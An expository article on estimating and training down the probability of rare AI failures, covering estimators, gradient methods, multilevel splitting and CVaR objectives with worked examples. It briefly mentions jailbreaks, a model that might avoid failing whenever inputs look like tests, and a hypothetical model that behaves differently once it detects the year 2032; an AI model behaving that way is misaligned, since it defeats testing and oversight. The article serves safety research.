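# Training AI models to lower their estimated probability of rare failures

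## Rare failures and why ordinary training misses them

Some machine-learning models fail in a particular way so rarely that their training data and tests contain no examples of it, yet the failure happens repeatedly once millions of people use the model. A small body of research tries to address this by estimating how likely the failure is and then training the model to lower that estimate. The estimation methods borrow from statistics, physics and engineering, where people have long needed the odds of very rare events such as aircraft accidents. The training methods are newer, and most recent work on them concerns neural networks, especially the large language models behind chat assistants.

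### The model, the inputs and the failure

Take an assistant that answers household questions. It should never tell a user to mix bleach with an acid cleaner, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Write *M* for the model, *x* for an input (here, the user's message) and *M*(*x*) for the reply. The failure event *C* is a yes-or-no test: *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 if the reply recommends the mixture, and 0 if it does not. The input distribution *D* states how likely each possible message is. The failure probability is then

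*p* = Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], with *x* drawn from *D*.

An estimator is any procedure that outputs a number *p̂* meant to be close to *p*. Wu and Hilton (2024) framed the problem this way for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and called it low probability estimation.

The definition leaves two choices open, and both matter. The first is the input distribution *D*. If one message in ten thousand is about cleaning products, and the bleach failure happens only in those messages, then *p* is ten thousand times larger over cleaning messages than over all messages. A failure probability therefore means very little unless its input distribution is also given.

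The other choice is the test *C*. A word filter might be enough for the bleach example, but most harms are harder to define. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model as the judge. They would formalise "writes buggy code" by passing the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and checking whether the answer ends in yes. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, proposes a panel of strong language models that investigates each output for anything suspicious. The Center is a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, and Wu and Hilton did their work there. Whatever form *C* takes, *p* is the probability that *C* flags an output, so *p* leaves out harm that the test misses and includes harmless replies that it flags. The Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* says that nobody yet knows how to build a detector for large-scale harm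 that avoids both errors.

Chat assistants also pick their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply one time and a dangerous one the next. The definition still applies, since the random draws can count as part of the input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests, using an automatic judge to grade the replies. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

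### The arithmetic of not seeing a failure

Suppose the bleach failure has *p* = 10⁻⁷, or one message in ten million, and training uses a million messages drawn independently from *D*. The expected number of failures in training is 10⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 90%. If the assistant is then released and answers a billion messages from the same distribution, the expected number of failures is 100.

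| Failure probability *p* | Expected failures in a million training inputs | Chance that training contains none | Expected failures in a billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 90% | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 99% | 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 99.9% | 1 |

Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day, so the hundred failures could happen daily.

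Testing, like training, can miss rare failures. If a developer tries *n* inputs and sees no failure, the usual 95% confidence bound puts the failure probability *p* below about 3/*n*. After a million tests without a failure, *p* could therefore still be about 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 3,000 failures per billion uses. To show with the same confidence that a billion uses will bring less than one failure on average, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, which is more tests than uses. Wu and Hilton point out that when *p* is below 1/*n*, the measured failure rate is almost always exactly zero. Testing then cannot distinguish a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

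### A failure that never appears gives no gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) changed slightly, and shifts the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is an average over the examples, so the gradient is also an average, with one term for each example. An input that never appears in training therefore has no effect on the gradient, and in the 90% of cases where the million messages contain no bleach failure, training never adjusts the weights in response to one.

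More data would help less than one might hope. Split the average loss into its two parts:

average loss = (1 − *p*) × (average loss on ordinary inputs) + *p* × (average loss on failures).

With *p* = 10⁻⁷, even a loss of 1,000 on each failure adds only 0.0001 to the average loss. A change to the weights that made ordinary replies very slightly better and the bleach replies twice as bad would still lower that average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies this averaging as the source of language models' vulnerability to rare inputs.

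Training also changes a model's behaviour on inputs it never saw, because all inputs share the same weights. A model that learns to refuse many dangerous requests will also refuse many that were not in its training data. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable outputs are often common in a freshly trained language model and that later safety training makes them improbable. This generalisation is probably why the bleach failure has a probability of 10⁻⁷ rather than 10⁻². But once failures are too rare to sample, the training objective doesn't measure how many remain, and training reduces them further only by accident.

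### Why one in ten million can matter

The simpler reason is scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare safety test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models handle each day. They stress that tests can miss failures even when the test inputs come from exactly the same distribution as real ones. A hundred failures in a billion queries is tolerable if each is a wrong opening time, but the Alignment Research Center has in mind an engineering assistant whose designs could cause large-scale harm, and there a single failure is too many.

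A rare failure can also become more common through distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in training. Suppose the bleach reply comes up only when someone asks about limescale in an unusual phrasing, as one message in ten million does. If a popular video then recommends that phrasing and the share rises to one in a thousand, the failure becomes ten thousand times as likely although the model has not changed. Attackers cause such shifts deliberately when they search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training. But Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary, non-malicious rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave distribution shift as the main reason to care about such small probabilities.

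A low *p* on today's inputs gives some protection when the inputs change. If no input becomes more than *K* times as likely as it was under *D*, the failure probability can rise by at most a factor of *K*, so cutting *p* tenfold also cuts the upper bound on failure probability after the shift tenfold. The bound doesn't apply when the new inputs had no probability under *D*. Hilton gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032. It behaves perfectly when it finds none, so its failure probability on present-day inputs is practically zero, but it behaves quite differently once it finds them.

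Wu and Hilton's remedy is to choose a wide *D* that gives at least a little probability to anything the model might encounter. An audience member asked Hilton why a probability measured on one distribution should tell us about a hostile one. He replied that every form of adversarial training has the same problem, since someone has to think of plausible situations in which the model might fail, but he was not sure that this was a very good answer. The objection seems fair against methods that keep *D* fixed. Relaxed adversarial training is partly a response to it, since an adversary searches for the distribution itself.

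### From an estimate to a training objective

If the average loss ignores rare failures, one can add a term that does not. Most of the proposals are variations on a single formula:

minimise over θ: *L*(θ) + λ log *p̂*(θ).

Here θ stands for the weights, *L* for the ordinary task loss, and λ for a positive constant that sets how much task performance the developer will give up for a lower estimate. The formula uses a logarithm because the raw probability is too small to affect the loss noticeably. Reducing *p̂* from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ would change a plain penalty by less than one ten-millionth, whereas with the logarithm each tenfold reduction lowers the loss by the same amount, about 2.3λ. However, an estimate of exactly zero sends the logarithm to minus infinity. Estimators do return zero, and Parulekar and Liu found this "collapse" common enough that they designed a new scoring rule to cope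 with it, so a practical version of the formula needs a floor under *p̂*. Wu and Hilton explain that if the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, gradient descent can lower it directly. Hilton also mentions a cruder method, estimating *p̂* for several models and keeping those with low estimates.

This differs from the usual use of an estimator, which is to measure a finished model. A developer might rely on *p̂* to decide whether to release the model, so its absolute size matters. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, the developer will expect one failure when the true expected number is a hundred. The direction of the error also matters. Parulekar and Liu tested estimators on small language models and found that the best one depended on how heavily the scoring penalized each kind of error. A method that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring punished underestimates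 heavily, and a less biased one usually did best when it treated both errors about equally.

An estimate *p̂* can be too inaccurate to use as a measurement and still work as a training signal. If *p̂* is always a hundred times too low, log *p̂* is off by a constant, which has no gradient, so training proceeds exactly as it would with the true value. The signal must correctly identify which changes to the weights make failures rarer. It must also take little enough compute to recompute many times, and it must stay informative on models created after it was validated.

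The last requirement is the hard one, because optimisation pushes the weights towards whatever makes *p̂* small, including regions where the estimator is wrong. This is a Goodhart effect, and it can leave the real risk unchanged. A developer who has trained against *p̂* therefore should not cite it as evidence of safety, and needs some other check. Most benchmarks of estimators don't test for this problem. Wu and Hilton, for instance, compared estimates with the true probabilities on fixed transformers of one, two and four layers, for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but did not train any model to lower the estimates.

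### The existing remedy, and the ways to estimate

Ordinary adversarial training, the standard remedy for rare failures, searches for individual inputs on which the model fails and trains on them, without using *p*. The Alignment Research Center argues against relying on it alone because users may stumble on failures the search missed, attackers may search with more resources than the developer had, and a capable model might avoid failing whenever its input looks like a test. Adversarial training also stops helping when the search finds no failures, because there is nothing to train on, even though the chance of failure may be well above zero.

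Estimators fall into four broad families, and they differ in how much they depend on finding a failure:

- Plain sampling draws inputs from *D* and counts failures, which works only while *p* is larger than about one over the number of draws.
- Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common and reweights the results; Angell and colleagues, for example, sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.
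- Analytic methods compute a mechanistic estimate from the weights and internal activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers), with no need for a failing input.
- Extrapolation gives each test input a continuous score for how close it came to failure, fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it to rarer cases, as Jones and colleagues do.

The choice of family affects the training as much as the estimate. Wu and Hilton observe that lowering an importance-sampling estimate is nearly the same as adversarial training, since both find failing inputs and train on them. The families that need no failing example could offer something new, but the evidence for them is weaker. In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling beat methods that fitted a distribution to the model's activations, and both beat plain sampling. Extrapolation can fail when real use includes a rare kind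 of input that the test set lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast of Jones and colleagues to real user messages marked as toxic. For all eleven language models they tested, it underpredicted the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

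## How a failure probability yields a gradient

Gradient descent can lower an estimate *p̂* only if a small change in the weights produces a small change in *p̂*. The most natural estimate, the fraction of sampled inputs on which the model fails, usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, no matter how unsafe the model is.

### Counting failures gives a gradient of zero

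Take a household assistant that always picks the next word with the highest internal score. On a message *x*, define its margin *m*(*x*, θ) as the score of the best safe word minus the score of the word "bleach". A positive margin means a safe reply and a negative one means a failure. The failure probability is the average, over inputs from *D*, of an indicator that equals 1 when the margin is below zero and 0 otherwise:

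*p*(θ) = E[1{*m*(*x*, θ) < 0}].

Suppose ten million sampled messages contain three failures. A tiny change to the weights moves every margin slightly, but the count stays at three unless a margin crosses zero, so the slope of the count is zero. If a margin crosses zero, the count jumps to two or four and has no slope at that point. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (Au and Cao, 2025) describes the same problem for engineering structures.

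The true *p* has a useful slope. When the weights change, a small share of all possible inputs crosses from safe to unsafe or back, and *p* changes by the net share that crosses. A finite sample is too coarse to show this change.

Estimating *p* at two nearby settings of a weight and dividing the difference by the step also approximates the gradient, but a smaller step needs more samples. Au and Cao explain that the variance of the result grows in proportion to one over the step size, even with the same random inputs in both runs. A neural network would also need two runs for every weight.

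### A worked example, and why the target is log *p*

Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 5 and standard deviation 1, and training can raise μ. Write Φ for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and φ for the height of its bell curve. Then:

- *p* = Φ(−5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷
- the derivative of *p* in μ is −φ(5) ≈ −1.5 × 10⁻⁶
- the derivative of log *p* in μ is −φ(5)/Φ(−5) ≈ −5.2

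The same calculation for other means shows what happens as a model gets safer:

| Mean margin μ | *p* | Derivative of *p* | Derivative of log *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | −5.4 × 10⁻² | −2.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | −4.4 × 10⁻³ | −3.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | −4.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | −5.2 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −6.2 |

Between μ = 2 and μ = 6 the gradient of *p* shrinks by a factor of about nine million, so training on *p* itself would stall long before the model was safe. The gradient of log *p* stays large enough to train on. With a step size of 0.01 at μ = 5, one step on log *p* raises the mean margin by 0.05 and cuts the failure probability by nearly a quarter, while one step on *p* raises the mean margin by 0.000000015.

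Au and Cao recommend the same rescaling. In their example with a normal distribution, where *p* is about 10⁻³, a 1% change in the mean changes *p* by about 3%, and a 1% change in the standard deviation changes it by about 10%. The standard deviation matters even more further out. At μ = 5, the derivative of log *p* with respect to the standard deviation is about 26, five times the size of the derivative with respect to the mean, so making the margins more uniform lowers log *p* five times as much, per unit, as raising them all.

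Using the logarithm is also a value judgment about how heavily to weight failures as they become rarer. The gradient of log *p* equals the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, so a penalty λ log *p* acts like a weight of λ/*p* on each failure. With λ = 0.1, the weight in the example is about 350,000, and it rises tenfold every time *p* falls tenfold. The penalty pulls on the mean harder at *p* = 10⁻¹² than at 10⁻⁷, so a developer who considers 10⁻¹² safe enough would have to switch it off by hand.

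### When the model's output is random

For a model that picks its words at random, the probabilities of the replies are smooth functions of the weights, even though the test *C* is not. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the model gives reply *y* to message *x*. Then

*p* = E over *x* of Σ π(*y* | *x*) *C*(*y*), summing over all replies *y*.

Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient (written ∇) falls on π alone. Since the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, one can replace ∇π by π ∇ log π, which turns the sum back into an average that sampling can estimate:

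∇*p* = E[*C*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)].

Dividing by *p* leaves an average over the failing cases only:

∇ log *p* = E[∇ log π(*y* | *x*) given that *C*(*y*) = 1].

Training can lower log *p* by collecting replies that failed and making each of them less likely. This follows from a rule called the score-function identity, the likelihood-ratio method or REINFORCE. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the rule to several groups in the 1960s, including one that was designing stable nuclear reactors.

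In the example, the formula gives the same result as the direct calculation. The random output is the margin itself, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ, and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to μ is *m* − μ. Failing draws have an average margin of about −0.19, so the average of *m* − μ over them is about −5.19.

The formula shows a second advantage of log *p*, which is that its gradient takes fewer draws to estimate. In the example, failing draws are so alike that a single one gives the gradient of log *p* to within about 3.5%, and plain sampling takes 3.5 million draws on average to produce one. The gradient of *p* also depends on how often failures occur, so estimating it to within 10% takes about a hundred failures, or 350 million draws. Real failures vary much more, and a network has many weights, so one failure would not be enough to estimate the gradient of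 log *p* for a network.

The usual way to reduce the variance is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from *C*. This introduces no bias, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all replies. However, a baseline hardly helps when failures are rare. Even the best one would cut the variance in the example by less than a thousandth of a percent, because almost all the variance comes from whether a failure occurs.

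The identity is unbiased under mild conditions, but it can fail if the weights change which outputs are possible. The survey's example is a uniform distribution between 0 and θ, whose mean rises at a rate of one half as θ grows, while the identity gives minus one half. A language model that gives every word some probability avoids this problem, but one that keeps only its most probable words at each step might not, since a change in the weights can change which words it keeps.

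Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains language models to get high scores from a reward model, uses the same identity with the reward in place of *C*. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that as the model improves, bad replies stop appearing in the samples, so training no longer corrects them directly.

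They demonstrated this on DistilGPT2, a small language model, with the prompt "This man is a" and replies of at most two tokens (words or pieces of words). Such short replies let them calculate exactly how likely the model was to produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Under standard reinforcement learning, that probability fell quickly and then levelled off. Their method, RePULSe, kept lowering it, with almost the same average reward. RePULSe trains a second model to sample from a distribution concentrated on low-reward replies, and adds a term that lowers the log-probability of the sampled replies.

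If that distribution contains only replies whose reward is below a threshold, the extra term is exactly the gradient of log *p* for the given prompt. But RePULSe averages this gradient over prompts, so it lowers the average of log *p* rather than the log of the average *p*. Suppose one prompt has a failure probability of 10⁻³ and another 10⁻¹². Cutting either one tenfold lowers the average of log *p* by the same amount, although only the first cut noticeably lowers the overall *p*. Reducing the second probability may be useful if an attacker could make that prompt common, but otherwise it wastes effort.

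In limited tests, Zhao and colleagues also found that the hard threshold worked worse than weighting each reply by exp(−β × reward), where β is a positive constant. They suspect that sometimes no sampled reply fell below the threshold, which left the second model with nothing to learn from. With the softer weights, the term lowers the logarithm of the average of exp(−β × reward), a smooth stand-in for a failure probability.

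### Smoothing the failure test

The identity does not help with the assistant that always picks its top word. Its only randomness is in which messages people send, and the weights do not affect that, so the gradient has to come from the margin.

A small change in the weights shifts each margin by a small amount. The only inputs that cross between safe and unsafe are those whose margin was already almost zero, so the change in *p* depends on how many such inputs there are and how fast their margins move. Au and Cao prove that

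∇*p* = −*h*(0) × E[∇*m* given that *m* = 0],

where *h*(0) is the probability density of the margin at zero. (They write it for a response that fails by being too high, which reverses the sign.) In the example *h*(0) = φ(5) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the margin rises one for one with μ, so the formula gives −1.5 × 10⁻⁶, as before.

The average over the boundary matters because a change can move every individual margin and still leave *p* unchanged. Au and Cao built such a case by adding two random terms and shifting weight from one to the other while keeping the total variance fixed. As many outcomes cross into failure as cross out of it. Training on one failing input at a time can run into the same problem if each repair makes another input fail.

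No sampled input has a margin of exactly zero, so one has to use inputs near it. The standard solution is to replace the indicator with an S-shaped function that goes from 1 to 0 over a width *w* around the boundary. Inputs within roughly *w* of failure then contribute to the gradient, whichever side they are on. Using Φ(−*m*/*w*) as the smooth function, the smoothed probability in the example is exactly Φ(−5/√(1 + *w*²)), so one can calculate what the smoothing costs:

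| Width *w* | Smoothed *p* | Derivative of its log in the mean | Value of reducing spread, relative to raising the mean | Draws needed for a 10% error in the gradient of smoothed *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (exact) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | −5.19 | 5.0 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | −5.14 | 4.95 | 160 million |
| 0.5 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | −4.18 | 4.0 | 1.2 million |
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | −2.68 | 2.5 | 7,300 |

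At *w* = 1 the gradient takes very little compute, but the estimate is about 700 times too high. That error alone would not matter for training. Smoothing also changes which improvements look best, as the fourth column shows, and this is a bigger problem. Under the true objective, reducing the spread is worth five times as much as raising the mean, but under the smoothed one it is worth only two and a half times as much. The inputs that dominate the gradient at this width have margins around 2.5, so they aren't failures or even near misses, and much of the training goes toward improving the average case.

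Au and Cao show that as the width *w* narrows, the bias shrinks in proportion to *w*² while the variance grows in proportion to 1/*w*. For normal margins, the relative bias in *p* is roughly (μ*w*)²/2 when *w* is small, so rarer failures need a smaller *w*. They set *w* with a standard rule that is optimal for normal data, and say that the right choice in general is an open issue.

*Gradients and Subgradients of Buffered Failure Probability* (2021) studies a different replacement for *p*. The buffered failure probability is the size of the worst group of cases whose average margin is zero. It is the inverse of CVaR, which fixes the size of the group and gives its average loss. It is never smaller than *p*, so it is a conservative estimate. In the example it is 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the derivative of its logarithm is −5.18, almost identical to the true value. The paper proves that it is differentiable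 under certain conditions, including that the margin is smooth in the parameters for almost every input. But a developer would still need samples from the worst millionth of cases to estimate it.

One could fit a normal distribution to sampled margins and differentiate the failure probability it implies, Φ(−mean/standard deviation), which requires no samples from the tail. This takes little compute and gives a smooth estimate, but margins in real networks aren't reliably normal. Wu and Hilton included a version of this as a baseline, using the gap between the target word's score and the highest score, and found it barely better than guessing the same constant for every word.

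### Splitting a rare event into stages

Both approaches still need samples at or near the boundary, and multilevel splitting is a way to get them. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a few thousand inputs from *D* and compute their margins.
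2. Set a threshold so that the worst tenth of the inputs fall below it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are as many inputs as before, then move each copy by a random walk that rejects any step back above the threshold.
4. Repeat with a lower threshold until it reaches zero, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

The random walk also has to respect *D*, so that the copies end up distributed like ordinary inputs that happen to fall below the threshold. In the example, the procedure takes seven stages:

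| Stage | Margin threshold | Surviving fraction | Probability so far | Contribution to the derivative of log *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ | −1.76 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 10⁻² | −0.91 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | −0.70 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | −0.52 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | −0.47 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.29 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.24 |

Because log *p* is the sum of the logarithms of the fractions, its derivative is the sum of the last column, −5.19. The contributions are calculated with the thresholds held fixed while μ changes.

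Differentiating the final product in software would give a gradient of zero, even when the estimate of *p* is accurate. Each surviving fraction is computed from a count, so its gradient is zero. The procedure also picks each threshold so that the fraction is 0.1, whatever the weights are.

Applying the boundary formula to the samples gives each stage's contribution as the boundary term at its own threshold minus the one at the previous threshold. Summing the stages cancels the intermediate terms and leaves only the term at zero. The gradient can therefore be estimated from only the samples near zero, the last threshold, and the earlier stages are used only to produce them. If each stage has 10,000 inputs, the last stage starts with inputs whose margins are below 0.25, and about 1,500 of them lie within 0.05 of zero. If these 1,500 were independent, they would give the density at zero to within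 3%. Plain sampling would need about ten billion draws to find as many.

The last step is simpler for a model with random outputs. The samples that survive to the end are failing cases, and the average of ∇ log π over them is the gradient of log *p*.

Au and Cao applied the boundary formula using subset simulation, the engineers' name for this kind of splitting. They used three stages of 1,000 samples each, enough to reach probabilities of about 10⁻³, and repeated the run 1,000 times. For the normal example, the estimated gradient divided by *p* was close to the true value for common failures but drifted from it once failures were rarer than about one in a hundred.

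The gradient was much harder to estimate for some parameters than for others. In a model of a five-storey building, the stiffness of the second storey matters only when that storey is the weakest, so its gradient was zero in 80% of samples and the estimates were noisy. Many weights in a large network may likewise affect only a few kinds of failure. In a vibrating structure, the estimates for one parameter varied about ten times as much as those for another, and Au and Cao could not fully explain why.

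Splitting has worked well as an estimator on neural networks. Webb and colleagues tested it on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network. Formal verification had shown that 172 of these could fail. Plain sampling, with ten billion samples per property, found no failures for 8 of the 172. Splitting found failures for all 172 and took about three seconds per run, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million weights, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling could produce an estimate.

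The estimate would be unbiased with perfect sampling, but a finite random walk leaves the copies correlated. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) attributes the bias of subset simulation to this correlation and to choosing the thresholds from the samples. Webb and colleagues found that keeping the worst tenth at each stage was a good compromise, and that keeping more made the estimates worse. They also had to set a floor on the estimated probability, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment, because the procedure never ends if failure is impossible.

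They computed the estimate while training an image classifier with an existing robustness method, but did not train any network to lower it. For the largest perturbations they tested, the classifier began to lose robustness after about 20 passes through the data. They also noted that the failing inputs could in principle serve as training data.

Parulekar and Liu brought splitting to language models in 2026, using gradients to make the random walk more efficient. They took these gradients with respect to the quantity being sampled, so the gradients show how to move a sample closer to failure, but not how to change the weights to make failures rarer.

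### What engineers had already worked out

Engineers met these problems when designing structures that rarely fail. In reliability-based design optimisation, a designer minimises the cost of a structure while keeping its failure probability below a limit. Another version adds the expected cost of failure to the cost of construction. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) works through a case with a construction cost proportional to the design parameter and a fixed cost of failure, which makes the penalty proportional to *p* rather than log *p*. The version with a limit stops rewarding reductions in *p* once it is below the limit, whereas a plain log penalty continues to reward them.

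The classic tool, the first-order reliability method, converts the random inputs to independent standard normal variables and finds the failing point closest to the origin, which is the most likely way to fail. It then replaces the true boundary between safe and unsafe with a flat one through that point. If the point is at distance β from the origin, the estimate is Φ(−β), a smooth function of the design. The estimate is exact in the worked example, where β = 5. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) notes that the estimate is an upper bound on the true probability if the failure region is convex. That condition is unlikely to hold for a large neural network, which can fail in many unconnected ways.

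According to *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018), the sensitivity measures that later prevailed in the field were derivatives of the failure probability with respect to parameters of the input distributions, such as the average load on a floor. The score-function identity handles these easily because changing such a parameter alters only how likely each input is. Parameters that alter the structure are harder because they move the boundary of the failure region. Au and Cao describe a line of work that handles them by smoothing the failure indicator. The weights of a model that always picks its top word are also parameters of this harder kind.

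*Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (2021) comes closest to how neural networks train. Topology optimisation decides where in a structure to put material. The method collects random design parameters that led to failure and fits an exponential formula to their distribution. By Bayes' rule, designs over-represented among the failures are riskier, so the slope of the fitted formula shows how to reduce the failure probability. The researchers believed they were the first to estimate such gradients by stochastic gradient descent, using only a handful of failures at each step. However, the fit had no unique solution, so the same failures could give different gradients.

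Neural networks have an advantage over most structures because backpropagation gives the gradient of the margin with respect to every weight at once, using about as much compute as calculating the margin. However, they often lack a good margin. An engineer can say how close a beam came to buckling, but a judge model that marks a reply as harmful or harmless doesn't show how close the reply came to causing harm. A developer who asks the judge for a score instead may be training against a number that doesn't measure this distance.

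## Training on the worst losses: CVaR and distributionally robust objectives

Splitting and smoothing both need inputs close to the failure boundary. A simpler way to make bad cases count for more is to average only the worst of the losses that training already computes. The average loss over the worst fraction α of cases is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall or the superquantile. Investors use it to judge portfolio losses.

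### Averaging the worst cases

Suppose a model's losses on ten examples are seven 0s, a 1, a 2 and a 9, with a mean of 1.2. The worst 20% are the 2 and the 9, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is their average, 5.5. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean of all ten losses, and at α = 0.1 it equals the largest loss, 9.

Sorting ten losses is easy, but with millions of examples every change to the weights changes the order. In 2000 the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that avoids sorting:

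CVaR = minimum over *t* of { *t* + (1/α) × E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] }.

Here *L* is the loss, E is the average over examples, and *t* is a trial threshold. For the ten losses at α = 0.2:

| Threshold *t* | Mean excess over *t* | *t* + mean excess / 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 7.0 |

Raising *t* by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of losses above *t*, divided by α. These changes cancel when exactly a fraction α of the losses lie above *t*, which in the example is true for any *t* between 1 and 2. The formula then gives *t* plus the average amount by which the worst losses exceed *t*, which equals the average of those losses.

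For a fixed *t* the expression is an ordinary average over examples, so gradient descent can adjust *t* along with the weights. Only examples with losses above *t* contribute to the gradient for the weights, and each counts 1/α times as much as usual. In the example, the losses of 2 and 9 count five times as much as in normal training, and the other eight have no effect on the weights.

### The same number as a worst-case reweighting

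CVaR is also the highest average loss an adversary could produce by reweighting the ten examples, if no example may get more than 1/α times its usual weight. With α = 0.2, each example can get at most half the total weight, so the adversary puts half on the example with loss 9 and half on the one with loss 2, and the average is again 5.5. Minimising CVaR is therefore a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), in which the nearby distributions are those that make no input more than 1/α times as likely. In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019), Curi, Jegelka and colleagues describe minimising CVaR as a guard against this kind of distribution shift. Probabilistically robust learning applies a similar idea to random changes to a single input.

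A cap on the weights is one way to define "nearby". Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between them. Suppose the adversary can choose any weights but pays a price of 1/τ per unit of KL divergence. Moving weight onto an example gains its loss, and the price of doing so rises with the logarithm of how far its weight has already grown. The two balance when every example's weight is proportional to exp(τ × loss). The adversary's best result, after paying, is

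(1/τ) log E[exp(τ*L*)].

This is the exponentially tilted loss. If the adversary instead has a fixed KL budget (a KL ball), its best weights have the same exponential form, and the ball's radius determines τ. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) studies the tilted loss as a general training objective and connects it to CVaR and DRO. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) uses the equivalence between the KL ball and the tilted loss for models whose predictions change the data they later meet, and treats the radius as a measure of the developer's risk aversion.

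The objectives weight the ten examples as follows:

| Example | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Tilted, τ = 0.2 | Tilted, τ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the seven 0s | 0.10 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| The 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| The 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.027 |
| The 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.384 | 0.888 |
| Value of the objective | 1.2 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Tilting gives every example some weight, but a single extreme loss can receive nearly all of the total. Zhao and colleagues preferred a soft version of RePULSe to a hard threshold. The soft version uses the same exponential weights, with the negative reward as the loss.

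The tilted loss also gives an upper bound on the failure probability *p*. An example counts as a failure if its loss is at least *c*. Since exp(τ(*L* − *c*)) is at least 1 on every failure and positive everywhere else, its average is at least the share of failures. For the ten losses with *c* = 9, the bound is 26% at τ = 0.2 and 11.3% at τ = 0.5, while the true share is 10%. Training that lowers the tilted loss therefore lowers the bound on *p*, as long as the average is over the whole input distribution rather than a sample from it.

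### From a tail average to a failure probability

The previous section applied the buffered failure probability, which is the inverse of CVaR, to margins, but the same idea works for any loss. For a threshold *c*, the buffered probability of exceedance is the share α at which CVaR equals *c*. Rockafellar and Royset proposed the inversion. According to *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018), they reasoned that since CVaR improves on a quantile, its inverse might improve on a plain probability.

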